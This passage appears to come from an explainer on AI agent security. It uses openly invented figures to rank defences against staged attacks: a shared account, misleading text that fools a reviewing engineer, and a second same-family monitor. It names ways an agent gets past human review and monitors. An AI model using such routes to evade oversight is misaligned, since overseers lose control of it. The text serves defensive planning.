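The company can check this ranking by staging attacks on a copy of the system. Suppose 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed: 18 through the shared account, nine through misleading text and three for unrelated reasons. Separate accounts would reduce the total to 12. If better evidence lets the engineer catch six of the nine misleading changes, that alone would leave 24, and both improvements would leave six. A second monitor from the same family might catch one or two.

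These numbers are invented, and another system could produce a different order. If the agent already had its own restricted account, the engineer's evidence would come first. The company should repeat the exercise after each change, because an attacker who can no longer use the shared account will try misleading text more often.
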